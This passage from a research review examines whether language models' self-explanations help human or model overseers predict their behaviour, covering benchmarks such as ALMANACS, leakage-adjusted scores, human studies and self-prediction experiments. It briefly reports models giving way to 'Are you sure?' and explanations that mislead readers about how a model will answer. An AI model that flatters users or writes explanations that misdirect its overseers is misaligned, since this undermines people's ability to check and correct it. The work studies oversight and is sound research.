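Poché and colleagues conclude that the observers mostly classified the texts themselves and that explanations changed their answers only slightly. As further evidence, they report that the answers to any two prompts agreed 77% to 90% of the time, even when one prompt contained only class names. Observers generally scored lower when told to reproduce the classifier's output even if they disagreed with it. Two very different concept explanations for the dentist, physician and surgeon classes led to the same average score, 0.712. One linked dentists to "teeth" and "dentistry", while the other mostly listed academic words such as "professor" and "scholarship".

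These results could also mean that the explanations were uninformative. Every observer already associates dentists with teeth. Neither list of words shows when the classifier mislabels a dentist as a surgeon, which an observer would need to predict the classifier's errors. Even an observer that made the best possible use of each list might therefore have scored the same with both.

The rationales are an even weaker test, because a separate language model with two billion parameters made them up after seeing the classifiers' decisions. It had no access to how the classifiers worked, so its reasons could hardly have helped anyone predict their peculiarities. The lack of any gain from the rationales is therefore weak evidence about self-explanations.

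### Hidden class names

*ConSim* replaces the class names with labels such as Class_0 and Class_1 to keep observers from relying on prior knowledge. An observer who sees no examples or explanations can then only guess which label goes with which kind of text.

To test this remedy, Poché and colleagues wrote explanations that just name the class instead of listing words associated with it, so they contain nothing about how the classifier works. When the observer could already see the class names, these explanations changed the average score by only 0.2 points compared with no explanation. When the names were hidden, they raised the score by 13.8 points, while the best real concept method raised it by about 11.6.

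An observer who learns that Class_0 means "surgeon" can go back to classifying the texts itself. Much of the best method's gain probably came from this, since the gain was far smaller when the class names were visible. Deleting the names from the explanations would not help, because words like "teeth" and "dentistry" identify the dentist class just as well. Poché and colleagues therefore recommend that any test with hidden class names include a baseline that simply reveals them.

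### ALMANACS

Another way to limit the value of prior knowledge is to ask questions that have no correct answer. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of such questions on twelve safety topics: advanced AI risk, everyday disputes about who behaved badly, harmful requests, hiring decisions, the goals of language models, misinformation, moral dilemmas, power seeking, self-preservation, situational awareness, strange hypotheticals and sycophancy.

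Each topic has 15 templates. A template describes a situation with five blanks, each with 15 possible phrases, and ends in a yes-or-no question. Mills and colleagues generated 500 training questions and 50 test questions from every template. The training questions use only some of the phrases, so the test questions contain both new combinations and phrases absent from training. This difference is meant to favour observers that understand why the target model answers as it does over those that only compare similar questions.

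The target models were Flan-Alpaca, with three billion parameters, and Vicuna, with seven billion. GPT-4, the observer, estimated the probability that the target model would answer yes to each test question. Its prompt included the ten most similar training questions from the same template, the target model's answers to them and, in some conditions, an explanation of each answer. The prompt never included an explanation of the answer GPT-4 had to predict. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, so lower figures are better.

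| Explanations that GPT-4 saw | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Counterfactuals | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Rationales | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

(The last two are lists of the words in the question that mattered most according to the model's attention weights or its gradients.)

None of the explanations reliably improved GPT-4's predictions. Most of the apparent harm from Vicuna's rationales comes from one topic, situational awareness, where they raised the divergence from 0.12 to 0.27. On the other eleven topics combined, results were nearly the same with and without rationales.

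The counterfactuals allow a rough equal-budget test. Each one is another training question, similar to the first, to which the target model gave a clearly different answer. GPT-4 received either ten answers with the model's rationales, or the same ten answers with a further answered question for each. The extra answers worked slightly better than the rationales for both models.

Mills and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 could use a good explanation. They replaced the target model with a simple formula that gives each of the five phrases a score and a weight. GPT-4's divergence was 0.54 without explanations, 0.30 with a vague but true description of the formula, and 0.16 with the exact weights and training-set scores. So GPT-4 could apply a true explanation to new questions. But this test was easier than the main experiment. Without explanations, GPT-4 predicted the formula worse than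 a constant guess at the average answer (0.41), so it had much more room to improve, and the explanations described the whole formula instead of ten individual decisions.

Ten human observers also made predictions on five of the topics. None of the explanations clearly helped them overall either, although rationales did help on hiring decisions. A peculiarity of GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to account for the whole result.

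Mayne and colleagues later did find gains from explanations. Newer models may explain themselves better, but size alone cannot account for the difference, since the small Gemma 3 4B had the highest normalized gain. An explanation at least as likely is that their observers saw only one answer, while GPT-4 saw ten, chosen from 500 for their similarity. Those ten may have left little for a rationale to add, but an overseer would need to collect all 500 answers to get such close matches.

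### Correcting for label leakage

The observers in ALMANACS and in Poché and colleagues' experiments predicted decisions without seeing explanations of those decisions. When observers do see an explanation, it can reveal the answer, a problem called label leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, with the options "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The model's explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted, so anyone can tell which option it chose without knowing the question.

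Hase and colleagues do not consider such explanations bad, since people's own explanations usually give away the answer too. They estimate that this happened in about 85% of human explanations for one dataset of commonsense questions, and 97% for SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. But an observer's accuracy then shows little about what else the explanation conveys. To correct for this, they have the observer make three predictions for every input *i*:

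- *aᵢ* = 1 if it predicts the output correctly from the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise;
- *bᵢ* = 1 if it does so from the input alone, and 0 otherwise;
- *kᵢ* = 1 if it does so from the explanation alone, and 0 otherwise.

An explanation with *kᵢ* = 1 counts as leaking. The leakage-adjusted score, LAS, is the average gain within each group, with both groups weighted equally:

LAS₀ = average of (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*) over inputs with *kᵢ* = 0

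LAS₁ = average of (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*) over inputs with *kᵢ* = 1

LAS = ½(LAS₀ + LAS₁).

Hase and colleagues trained T5, a small language model, to act as the observer. They compared explanations by people with those of several models that had learned from human examples to explain their answers. All figures are percentages.

| Source of the explanations | SNLI accuracy | SNLI LAS | Commonsense accuracy | Commonsense LAS |
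|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4 | 4.3 | 90.1 | 14.7 |
| Model that answers, then explains | 100.0 | 4.3 | 92.3 | −1.3 |
| Model that explains without seeing its answer | 93.7 | −15.8 | 81.1 | −7.1 |
| Model that explains, then answers | 93.9 | 0.6 | 82.2 | 3.8 |
| Model that explains every option, then chooses | 99.8 | 6.7 | 88.5 | 10.3 |

On the commonsense questions, the observer was more accurate with explanations from the model that answers first than with human explanations, but that model's adjusted score was around zero. Its explanations mostly revealed which option it had chosen. Hase and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate explanations, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

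The correction is only partial. Within the leaking group, an explanation that only repeats the answer still counts as a gain whenever the observer could not have guessed the answer from the input. Pruthi and colleagues note that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks, and can be high if all but one do. Suppose an observer is right 70% of the time without explanations, and 999 out of 1,000 explanations just state the answer. LAS₁ is then 30 points. The one remaining explanation determines LAS₀, which can be −100, 0 or 100 points, so the final score is −35, 15 or 65. That one explanation can change the score by up to 100 points, and even the middle score is positive, although nearly all the explanations contain nothing but the answer.

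The score also depends on what the observer recognises as leakage. When three of the researchers made the predictions themselves for 600 cases, they could infer the answer from the explanation in 87 cases where T5 could not, while T5 could do so in 45 cases where they could not.

### Explanations only during learning

Pruthi and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the observer explanations only during training. One observer is trained on *n* inputs and decisions, and a second is trained on the same *n* cases with explanations. Both then predict decisions on new inputs without explanations. The value of the explanations is the second observer's accuracy on the new inputs minus the first's, *A*ᵣ(*n*) − *A*(*n*).

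An explanation that only reveals the decision on a training input is useless here, because the observer already has that decision and gets no explanation with the next input. To confirm this, Pruthi and colleagues made up highlights that mark the first tenth of a film review's words if the target model called the review positive, and the second tenth if it called it negative. An observer that saw these highlights during the test would score perfectly. The table shows the percentage of the target model's decisions that BERT, a small language model, predicted correctly after seeing the highlights only during training. It also gives results for three ordinary highlighting methods.

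| Highlights during training | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| Code for the decision | 82.8 | 88.3 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 |

The code made the observer worse. The table also contains an equal-budget test that Pruthi and colleagues do not discuss. An observer learned more from 1,000 reviews with attention highlights than from 2,000 reviews without highlights (93.9% compared with 92.6%). With integrated gradients the two were equal, and with LIME the 2,000 plain reviews were better. When the observer was an older type of network, 2,000 plain reviews were slightly better than 1,000 with any of the highlights.

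An overseer who can only ask the target model questions cannot see its attention weights. Human highlights are closer to rationales, which an overseer can ask for. In another experiment, the observer learned to predict people's judgements of film reviews, and those people had marked the passages that supported their judgements. The observer reached 81.5% accuracy with 600 marked reviews and 81.1% with 1,200 unmarked ones, so marking a review helped about as much as judging another one. Pando's estimate for faithful rationales is roughly the same.

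Some recent work includes explanations in the test. In one experiment in Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, observers see highlights both while learning and while predicting. Their predictions of the target models improved by up to 7.9 points of F1, but some of that gain may be leakage. Sun argues that leakage is not a concern because highlights contain only words from the input. So does Pruthi and colleagues' code, however, and it reveals every decision. Ordinary highlights can also reveal decisions to some extent. If a review praises the acting and criticises the plot, highlighting the criticism suggests that the model called the review negative.

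Keeping explanations out of the test does not remove every kind of leakage. Poché and colleagues' observers never saw an explanation of a decision they had to predict, yet when the class names were hidden, they still did best with explanations that only named the classes. Pruthi and colleagues' method stops an explanation from revealing a particular answer, but the observer can still learn what the labels mean and then answer everything from its own knowledge.

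### Empty explanations and unused ones

When explanations don't improve an observer's predictions, an experimenter can learn more by testing the same observer with explanations known to be true and informative, and with real explanations they have corrupted or replaced with false ones.

| Effect of a known true explanation | Effect of an altered explanation | Likely reason for the original lack of gain |
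|---|---|---|
| Predictions improve | Predictions change | The explanations added little |
| No improvement | Predictions stay the same | The observer did not use them |
| No improvement | Predictions change | The observer read them but could not apply them |

Pando included both kinds of text, and both affected GPT-5.1. Its invented rules also made prior knowledge useless. The tiny gain from models that had never learned to explain themselves is therefore best explained by their rationales containing little information. ALMANACS used only true explanations, which GPT-4 could apply, so its result also suggests, less strongly, that the rationales added little. Pruthi and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they deleted more of the human highlights, which is good evidence that their observer was using the highlights.

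Poché and colleagues ran neither control with class names visible, and they say their results do not establish that the observers ignored the explanations. Even the most similar pair of prompts led to different answers in about 10% of cases, so the added text had some effect. But almost any change to a prompt alters some of a language model's answers. Testing an irrelevant passage of the same length would have shown how much of the 10% came from the explanations' content.

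An informative explanation that the observer uses well can also produce no gain if the observer has already learned the same thing from the target model's answers. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments on question answering, a model's explanations raised the observer's F1 by 7.9 points when the observer learned from 250 examples and by 2.9 points with 4,000. The benefit disappeared with 16,000. An experimenter has to repeat the test with different numbers of answered cases to detect this. If the gain is large with few cases and vanishes with many, the explanations were informative, but an overseer who could make the larger number of queries would not have needed them.

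## Human observers given explanations or only the model's answers

The overseer of a deployed model is often a person, and people don't read explanations the way language models do. They forget details, get tired, and may believe a reason because it is well written. Studies with people are hard to scale, as Poché and colleagues note, but language-model observers may bypass the explanations. In the few studies with human observers, explanations brought small or uncertain benefits. Showing people the model's actual answers brought the largest improvement.

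### Predicting GPT-4 before and after reading its explanation

In January 2026, Hong and Roth published *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which includes an experiment with 28 student volunteers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. Hong and Roth told them to give GPT-4's likely answer, even if they thought it was wrong. Participants then saw the same material with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again. Both times, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a short reason for their prediction.

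The 50 starter questions came from StrategyQA, a public set of general-knowledge questions that take several steps to answer. Each had seven follow-ups. Three language models each wrote one, with instructions to ask something whose answer a reader could confidently guess from the first answer. The other four follow-ups each changed the starter question in a set way.

| Follow-up question | Example of the change | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
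|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58 | 58 |
| Reversed assumption | France has a president instead of a king | 36 | 40 |
| Added context | the animal is a large wild tiger | 76 | 82 |
| Replaced term | "a car" becomes "a sports car" | 76 | 80 |
| Changed quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82 | 84 |
| All seven types | | 61.4 | 63.4 |

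(Accuracies are percentages.)

The explanations raised overall accuracy by two percentage points. This removed about 5% of the participants' errors, while explanations removed about a third of the errors made by language-model observers of frontier models. Hong and Roth report 100 questions for each type, so the gain amounts to about 14 predictions out of 700. They give no significance test, and a score of 61% on 700 independent predictions has a standard error of almost two points.

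After reading the explanations, people were hardly more accurate but felt far surer of their predictions, with confidence rising from 3.21 to 4.38. This could make an overseer worse off, because someone who feels sure of a prediction has less reason to check it with another query.

Two features of the design make the small gain hard to interpret. Participants always predicted first without the explanation and then with it, so part of the gain may come from seeing each question a second time. The guidelines also described the explanation as GPT-4's reasoning for the follow-up question, when it concerned the starter question. Participants who believed this would have expected GPT-4 to repeat its first answer. That expectation could have hidden a benefit on follow-ups where the answer changed.

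### Two language-model judges on the same task

Hong and Roth also had two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1, make predictions on a larger set of questions. Explanations raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy by about 30 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the human participants had to choose yes or no.

This difference accounts for much of the apparent benefit. The table shows GPT-4.1's results when it read GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, averaged over the seven types of follow-up.

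| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which it guessed | 64 | 81 |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 84 | 86 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 54 | 70 |
| Accuracy if it had tossed a coin instead of declining | 72 | 79 |

(All figures are percentages. The last row is a calculation from the others and is not in the paper.)

With coin tosses, the gain would have been about 7 points instead of 16. That is still more than the human participants gained, but the judges agreed poorly with the participants. GPT-3.5-turbo made the same prediction as the participants 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. GPT-4.1 matched the participants 56.6% of the time in both phases, averaged over the seven types. Coin tosses would match half the time, so the judges' large gains are weak evidence of how much explanations help people.

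### A useful criterion and a persuasive detail

The participants' written reasons show how they used the explanations. One participant had to predict GPT-4's answer to a follow-up that apparently asked whether few American students are guaranteed lunch at school. GPT-4's explanation mentioned the National School Lunch Program, which provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible students. From the word "eligible", the participant inferred that only some students qualify, and that GPT-4 would therefore agree that few are guaranteed lunch. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that helps by stating a criterion that the model also applies to the follow-up.

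In another case, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work dangerous. The comparison sounded relevant but did not determine GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how a persuasive explanation can lead someone to abandon a correct prediction for a wrong one.

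Explanations were also of little use when the follow-up changed a condition that they did not address clearly. One starter question asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, explaining that Oscars have a different purpose, shape and weight, and that the game would probably damage them. The follow-up asked about Oscars modified to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. This change removes the objections about shape and weight but leaves those about purpose and damage. Since GPT-4 did not indicate which objection was decisive, a participant could use the same explanation to defend either prediction. One more sentence on whether Oscars of the right shape and weight would work could have resolved the ambiguity.

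### Answers and heat maps in visual question answering

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) is an early direct comparison of explanations with answers. The researchers recruited 280 online workers to predict the behaviour of a model that answers questions about photographs. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others picked its exact answer from a list. Each worker saw a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different images, the first 50 for training and the rest for the test.

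Some workers received feedback during training. Those predicting the model's exact answer saw its actual answer after each prediction, and those judging correctness saw whether the model had been right. Nobody received feedback during the test.

| Predictor | Whether the model is right | The model's exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every image | 58.3 | 31.4 |
| Workers without feedback | 62.7 | 21.3 |
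| Workers with feedback | 75.8 | 51.1 |

(Figures are percentages of correct predictions. The first row always guesses that the model is right, or always gives its most common answer to that question.)

Feedback raised the accuracy of exact predictions by 29.8 points. Some of this gain came from learning what kind of answer to expect, such as "daytime" rather than a clock time. But workers with feedback also did about 20 points better than someone who always gave the model's most common answer to the question, so they had evidently learned which features of an image went with which answers. For example, they noticed that the model was bad at counting people and relied on the rough layout of the scene.

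Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers themselves;
- attention maps, which highlight the parts of the image and the words of the question to which the model gives most weight;
- Grad-CAM, another kind of heat map, which highlights the image regions behind the model's most confident answer.

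None of the explanations produced a statistically significant improvement, whether workers saw them with feedback throughout, with feedback during training only, or without any feedback during the test. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations that were not there.

The heat maps probably contained useful information about whether the model would be right. A small neural network that received the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted this correctly 73.1% of the time, compared with 65% for one that received the question and general image features. These networks trained on far more examples than any worker saw, so people may have been unable to extract the information from 50 images.

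Later studies of visual explanations had mixed results. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) found that when a model was going to answer wrongly, explanations helped people predict this. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested heat maps and similar methods with 1,150 participants and found that their usefulness varied widely across three practical scenarios. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) compared heat maps with showing people three similar images. People who saw the similar images were better at judging whether an image classifier was right about everyday photographs.

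### Five explanation methods for text and tables

Hase and Bansal ran their experiment with 32 students and two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's decisions and predicted its decisions on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the decisions on those new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's decision on an altered version of an input, first without and then with an explanation of its decision on the original.

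| Method | What the student sees | Reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | weights for the features that mattered most near this input | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | a condition that nearly always leads to this decision | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | the most similar known example, with important features | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
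| Decision boundary | edits that lead step by step to the opposite decision | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | a combination of the other four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

(Figures are changes in accuracy in percentage points. The middle two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data. Bold marks statistically significant results.)

Only LIME on census data and Prototype on the counterfactual test clearly helped. Even these results are uncertain, because one of the table's 20 comparisons would be expected to look significant at the 5% level by chance. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 8 to 13 points either way, so the other methods may also have helped. As in Hong and Roth's experiment, students always saw the explanations on their second attempt, and no control group repeated the task without them.

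The individual cases resemble those from GPT-4. The model classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME identified "funny" and "moment" as the main reasons. The altered review kept both words. Among students who saw the LIME or Prototype explanation, correct predictions rose from three out of six to five out of six. The explanation was less useful in another case, where the anchor for a positive decision was the word "bittersweet" but the altered review replaced it with "teary". The anchor therefore gave no information about the new version. The model's decision changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 responses across all the methods predicted this.

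Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model had made its decision, but these ratings did not reliably predict whether the explanation helped. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The Composite explanations received some of the highest ratings but produced no clear improvement.

### Convincing explanations and precise ones

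Chen and colleagues extended counterfactual tests to language models' free-form explanations. In one example, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answers that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation is sensible and factually correct, but it misleads the reader about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

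To measure how often this happens, language models write several follow-up questions for each explanation. Human annotators decide whether the original question, answer and explanation together imply an answer to each follow-up. They may use common knowledge to fill gaps but must otherwise stick to the explanation. Let *C*\* be the set of follow-ups for which they can infer an answer, *h*(*x*′) the answer they infer for follow-up *x*′, and *o*(*x*′) the model's actual answer. Then

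precision = (number of *x*′ in *C*\* for which *h*(*x*′) = *o*(*x*′)) / (number of *x*′ in *C*\*).

If annotators can infer answers to six follow-ups and the model gives the expected answer to five, the explanation's precision is 83%. Chen and colleagues separately measure generality, which is higher when the follow-ups in *C*\* differ more from one another.

| Explanation | StrategyQA, human annotators | Preferred replies, GPT-4 as annotator |
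|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reasoning before the answer | 77.3 | 86.3 |
| GPT-3.5, explanation after the answer | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4, reasoning before the answer | 81.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4, explanation after the answer | 83.9 | 91.5 |

(Figures are precision in percent. In the last column, the model chooses the better of two replies to a user's post.)

About one in five of the predictions people drew from the explanations on StrategyQA was wrong. In a later summary, Chen and colleagues add that explanations written by people were far more precise. But precision does not measure how much an explanation adds, because annotators also saw the model's first answer and were never tested without an explanation. It also leaves out the roughly 40% of StrategyQA follow-ups for which annotators could not infer an answer.

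Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the annotator for preferred replies because it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The poor agreement that Hong and Roth found is consistent with this, because their participants had to guess even when an explanation implied nothing, while Chen and colleagues' annotators judged what it implied.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible each StrategyQA explanation was, based on its factual correctness and logical coherence. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012 and 0.021 on two standard measures). Different raters' plausibility scores correlated at about 0.38, so the ratings were not pure noise. However, each explanation's precision was estimated from only about six usable follow-ups, and such a rough estimate would weaken any real correlation. The result is more credible because Hase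 and Bansal used very different explanations and also found no clear link between ratings and usefulness. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make their behaviour easier to predict.

### Heat maps and words

The failure of heat maps in 2018 is poor evidence about written explanations. A heat map shows which parts of an image were relevant to the model's answer, but not how the model used them. A viewer who sees an umbrella highlighted still does not know what the model would answer if the umbrella were another colour. A sentence can state a rule that covers many images, such as that the model names the most common colour in the picture. The amount of context matters even among written explanations, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* showed with the gap between single words and whole sentences. That experiment used language-model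 observers, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely such results match human understanding.

A language model can also write a fluent explanation that has no connection to the computation behind its answer, and readers interpret it as they would another person's. Heat maps mostly avoid this risk. An algorithm computes them from the model's internal workings, so they have some connection to the computation even if people misread them.

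Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell how one step in a model's written reasoning affects the next. They took the reasoning of two models on simple arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence counted as an influence. Across 50 questions, 80 participants tried to pick the influential sentence out of four. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

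In one example from the experiment by Levy and colleagues, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might choose the earlier sentence that repeats the distance, but the correct choice was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. The original problem also gave the distance, so the model could still find it there after the researchers removed the repetition. Participants may therefore sometimes have picked a sentence that the model used but did not need. The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting the effect of deleting a sentence, but not that they misunderstand the reasoning altogether. The researchers also did not test whether reading the reasoning helps people predict answers to new questions.

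### An equal-budget study with people

None of these experiments compared explanations and answers on an equal budget. Chandrasekaran and colleagues came closest, showing some workers answers without explanations and others explanations without answers, but they did not match the groups on time or effort. An equal-budget study would need at least three groups: one shown a set of answered questions, one shown the same set with explanations, and one shown the same set plus more answered questions.

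The number of extra questions could be based on reading time. Hase and Bansal kept the number of examples constant and let students read at their own pace, but they mention keeping exposure time constant as an alternative. GPT-4's explanation about the Oscars has 105 words, while the question and answer together have 15. A participant could read about seven more answered questions in the time it takes to read the explanation.

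Two well-chosen questions could settle the follow-up about Oscars and bowling, for example by changing only the Oscars' weight and then also their shape, while seven unrelated questions would teach the participant nothing about it. The study should therefore let some participants choose their own queries. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) is a precedent, because its participants could edit a text and immediately see how the model's prediction and explanation changed. An equal-budget study would have to hide the explanations from the participants who get extra queries, to separate the benefit of querying from the benefit of reading explanations.

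The choice of task could determine the result. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, workers saw the same question 100 times, so each answer could help them predict later ones. StrategyQA questions cover unrelated subjects, which favours explanations. An overseer's task is usually closer to the repeated question, as when a model approves or refuses many similar requests. Testing people on such a task would also show whether explanations still help someone who has already seen dozens of decisions.

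Each participant should belong to only one group, because anyone who has learned the model's habits will carry that knowledge into the next condition. People might also improve just because they are answering the same questions a second time, which could be mistaken for a benefit of explanations. But using separate groups requires many participants. If accuracy is about 60%, detecting a five-point difference between two groups with 80% power takes about 1,500 predictions per group, or 30 people making 50 predictions each. A two-point difference like the one Hong and Roth observed would take about 9,400 predictions per group, or 190 people. The actual requirements would be higher, since predictions by the same person are not independent.

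## Models describing themselves and observers trained on their outputs

Most of the observers described so far had seen between one and a few dozen of the target model's answers. An overseer can instead train an observer on thousands. If the target model describes itself better than this observer does, its self-descriptions contain information the observer could not learn from the answers. Mayne and colleagues could not show this by swapping explanations between models, because the other models had not been trained on the target's answers. Other researchers have trained observers on a target model's answers.

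### Self-prediction and cross-prediction

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own answers. They showed a model a prompt, such as an instruction to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount", and asked it for one property of the completion it would write, such as the second letter. They then gave the model the prompt alone in a separate conversation. If it wrote "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u".

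For other questions, the model had to predict the first or third word of its answer, whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. It had to respond without writing out any reasoning. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 such questions about its own behaviour, drawn from six sets of prompts, and tested it on six other sets. For example, a model trained to predict the second letter of its Wikipedia completions might be tested on predicting the second letter of the next animal it would name in a list.

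The outside observer was a second model, fine-tuned on the same 30,000 questions and answers about the first. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the first model's behavior.

| Model predicted | Question | By itself | By the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Properties of short answers | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | Properties of short answers | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
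| Llama 3.1 70B | Whether it gives way to "Are you sure?" | 74.5 | 76.5 (GPT-4o) |

(All figures are percentages.)

On short answers, GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did. General ability cannot explain Llama's advantage in predicting itself, because GPT-4o is the more capable model. The training was essential, since GPT-4o got only 32.6% of predictions about itself right beforehand. Even after training, the much weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one point in predicting itself.

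More training data would probably not have closed the gap. When Binder and colleagues varied the number of training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. That is higher than the 31.8% in the main comparison and reduces Llama's advantage from about 17 points to 13.

Llama also learned how likely each of its answers was, although its training had included only the most likely one. For the second letters of animal names, training reduced the average gap between its predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points. Training the outside observer reduced the gap only to 21.3 points.

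Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, internally working out that it would write "Fuji" and then picking out the second letter. This would give it information about that particular answer that 30,000 other answers do not contain. But an overseer can get the same information more easily by submitting the prompt, which takes one query, just like asking for the prediction, and reveals the whole answer. Self-prediction therefore fails the equal-budget test here, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no practical application for this reason.

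### A change in behaviour, and tasks without an advantage

A model that had only memorised facts about itself would keep reporting them after its behaviour changed. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training examples were ordinary prompts and answers, with no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On new prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

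GPT-4o's predictions had therefore partly followed the change in its behaviour. However, Binder and colleagues did not train an outside observer on the same 1,000 answers, and such an observer might have guessed that GPT-4o would now answer more like Claude. GPT-4o also lost the ability to predict its changed behaviour after fine-tuning on more of Claude's answers.

The self-prediction advantage disappeared on questions closer to what an overseer wants to know. A model may change its answer when the user asks "Are you sure?". Llama could learn to predict when it would do this, but GPT-4o learned to predict it equally well from a record of Llama's behavior. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a user's stated opinion would sway them. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) similarly found no consistent advantage when models learned to predict whether their own answers would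 be correct.

Even the self-trained models failed on longer answers. They could not predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether they would review a film favourably, any better than by always guessing the most common answer. Self-simulation would explain this, since a model can work out one word internally but probably not a whole story. It would also explain the tie on "Are you sure?" if giving in is a general habit that depends on recognisable features of the question, because an observer can learn such a habit from examples. The next word after "Mount" may instead depend on details of one model that no reasonable number of examples would reveal.

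### Preference weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models to report their decision rule, not just their next answer. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary customers. One customer, called Macbeth, always chose between two flats, and another between two refrigerators. Each option had five attributes, such as a flat's size and ceiling height. Each customer had a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute and preferred the option with the higher weighted total.

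The models learned from 50 choices per customer and never saw the weights. Because the weights were random, common sense was no help: Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices for each customer and used logistic regression to estimate the weights it was actually using. If the options score *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* on attribute *i*, a regression of this kind assumes that

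probability of choosing *a* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = Σ *βᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*),

and finds the weights *βᵢ* that make the observed choices most probable. If the model keeps choosing higher ceilings at the expense of floor space, the regression gives ceilings the larger weight. These estimates correlated at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini with the random weights that the researchers had tried to instil.

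Plunkett and colleagues collected the self-reports by showing the model two options and asking how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model did not state its choice and could not see its earlier choices, so it could not infer the weights from them. The researchers averaged ten reports for each customer and compared the averages with the regression estimates.

| Reports compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
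|---|---|---|
| Original model, which had not learned the preferences | .10 | −.01 |
| Model that had learned the preferences from choices | .54 | .50 |
| The same model after training on correct reports | .74 | .75 |
| Preferences nobody had instilled, before that training | .46 | .40 |
| Preferences nobody had instilled, after that training | .71 | .70 |

(All figures are correlations.)

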